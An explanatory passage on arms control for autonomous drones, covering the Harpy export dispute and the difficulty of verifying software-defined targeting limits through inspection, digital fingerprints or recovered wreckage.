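Pressure from an ally can work better than a multilateral export control list. In the 1990s, Israel sold China the Harpy, a weapon that searches for radar signals and dives into their source. When China sent its Harpys back for work in 2004, the United States objected and suspended some defence cooperation with Israel. Israel returned them without an upgrade and later tightened its export law. The United States had leverage because Israel depended on it for weapons, and US officials knew exactly which weapons to ask about. But the idea still spread, and China later displayed the ASN-301,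 which closely resembles the Harpy.

### The same drone with different software

Compliance with any of these limits would be hard to check. A drone with a camera, a small computer and a warhead is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot marks each target. If its software searches a field for tanks, the ICRC would allow it within limits, but if the target list also includes infantry, the ICRC would ban it. Removing one entry from the target list of a drone such as Ukraine's Saker Scout could therefore change which rule applies, and an inspector looking at the airframe would see no difference.

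Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but few armies would show an enemy how their drones recognise tanks, since the enemy could use this to hide its own tanks. A state could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector could then confirm that a drone carried the approved version without reading the software. This would not prove that the approved version obeyed the treaty, and the army could install a different version after the inspector left.

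The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a similar problem, because many industrial chemicals can also be used as weapons. It bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, and inspectors visit declared plants to check that the quantities fit the declared use. Inspectors can't check software this way, because one copy can be duplicated for a whole fleet.

Wreckage can also provide evidence. If investigators recovered a readable computer from 5% of the strikes by a state that was breaking the rules, they would have a 64% chance of recovering at least one after 20 strikes and a 99% chance after 100. The state could therefore probably deny a single strike but not a long campaign. A readable computer would show what the drone was able to do, but might not show whether a person had marked the target before the link broke.

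This kind of evidence is also easy to suppress. If encryption cut the share of readable computers to 0.1%, the chance of finding one after 100 strikes would fall to about 10%. Rivals that expect violations to stay hidden have little reason to hold back, and restraint in an arms race is fragile for the same reason. The blinding-laser protocol has held without inspections, but its members had little to gain from cheating.
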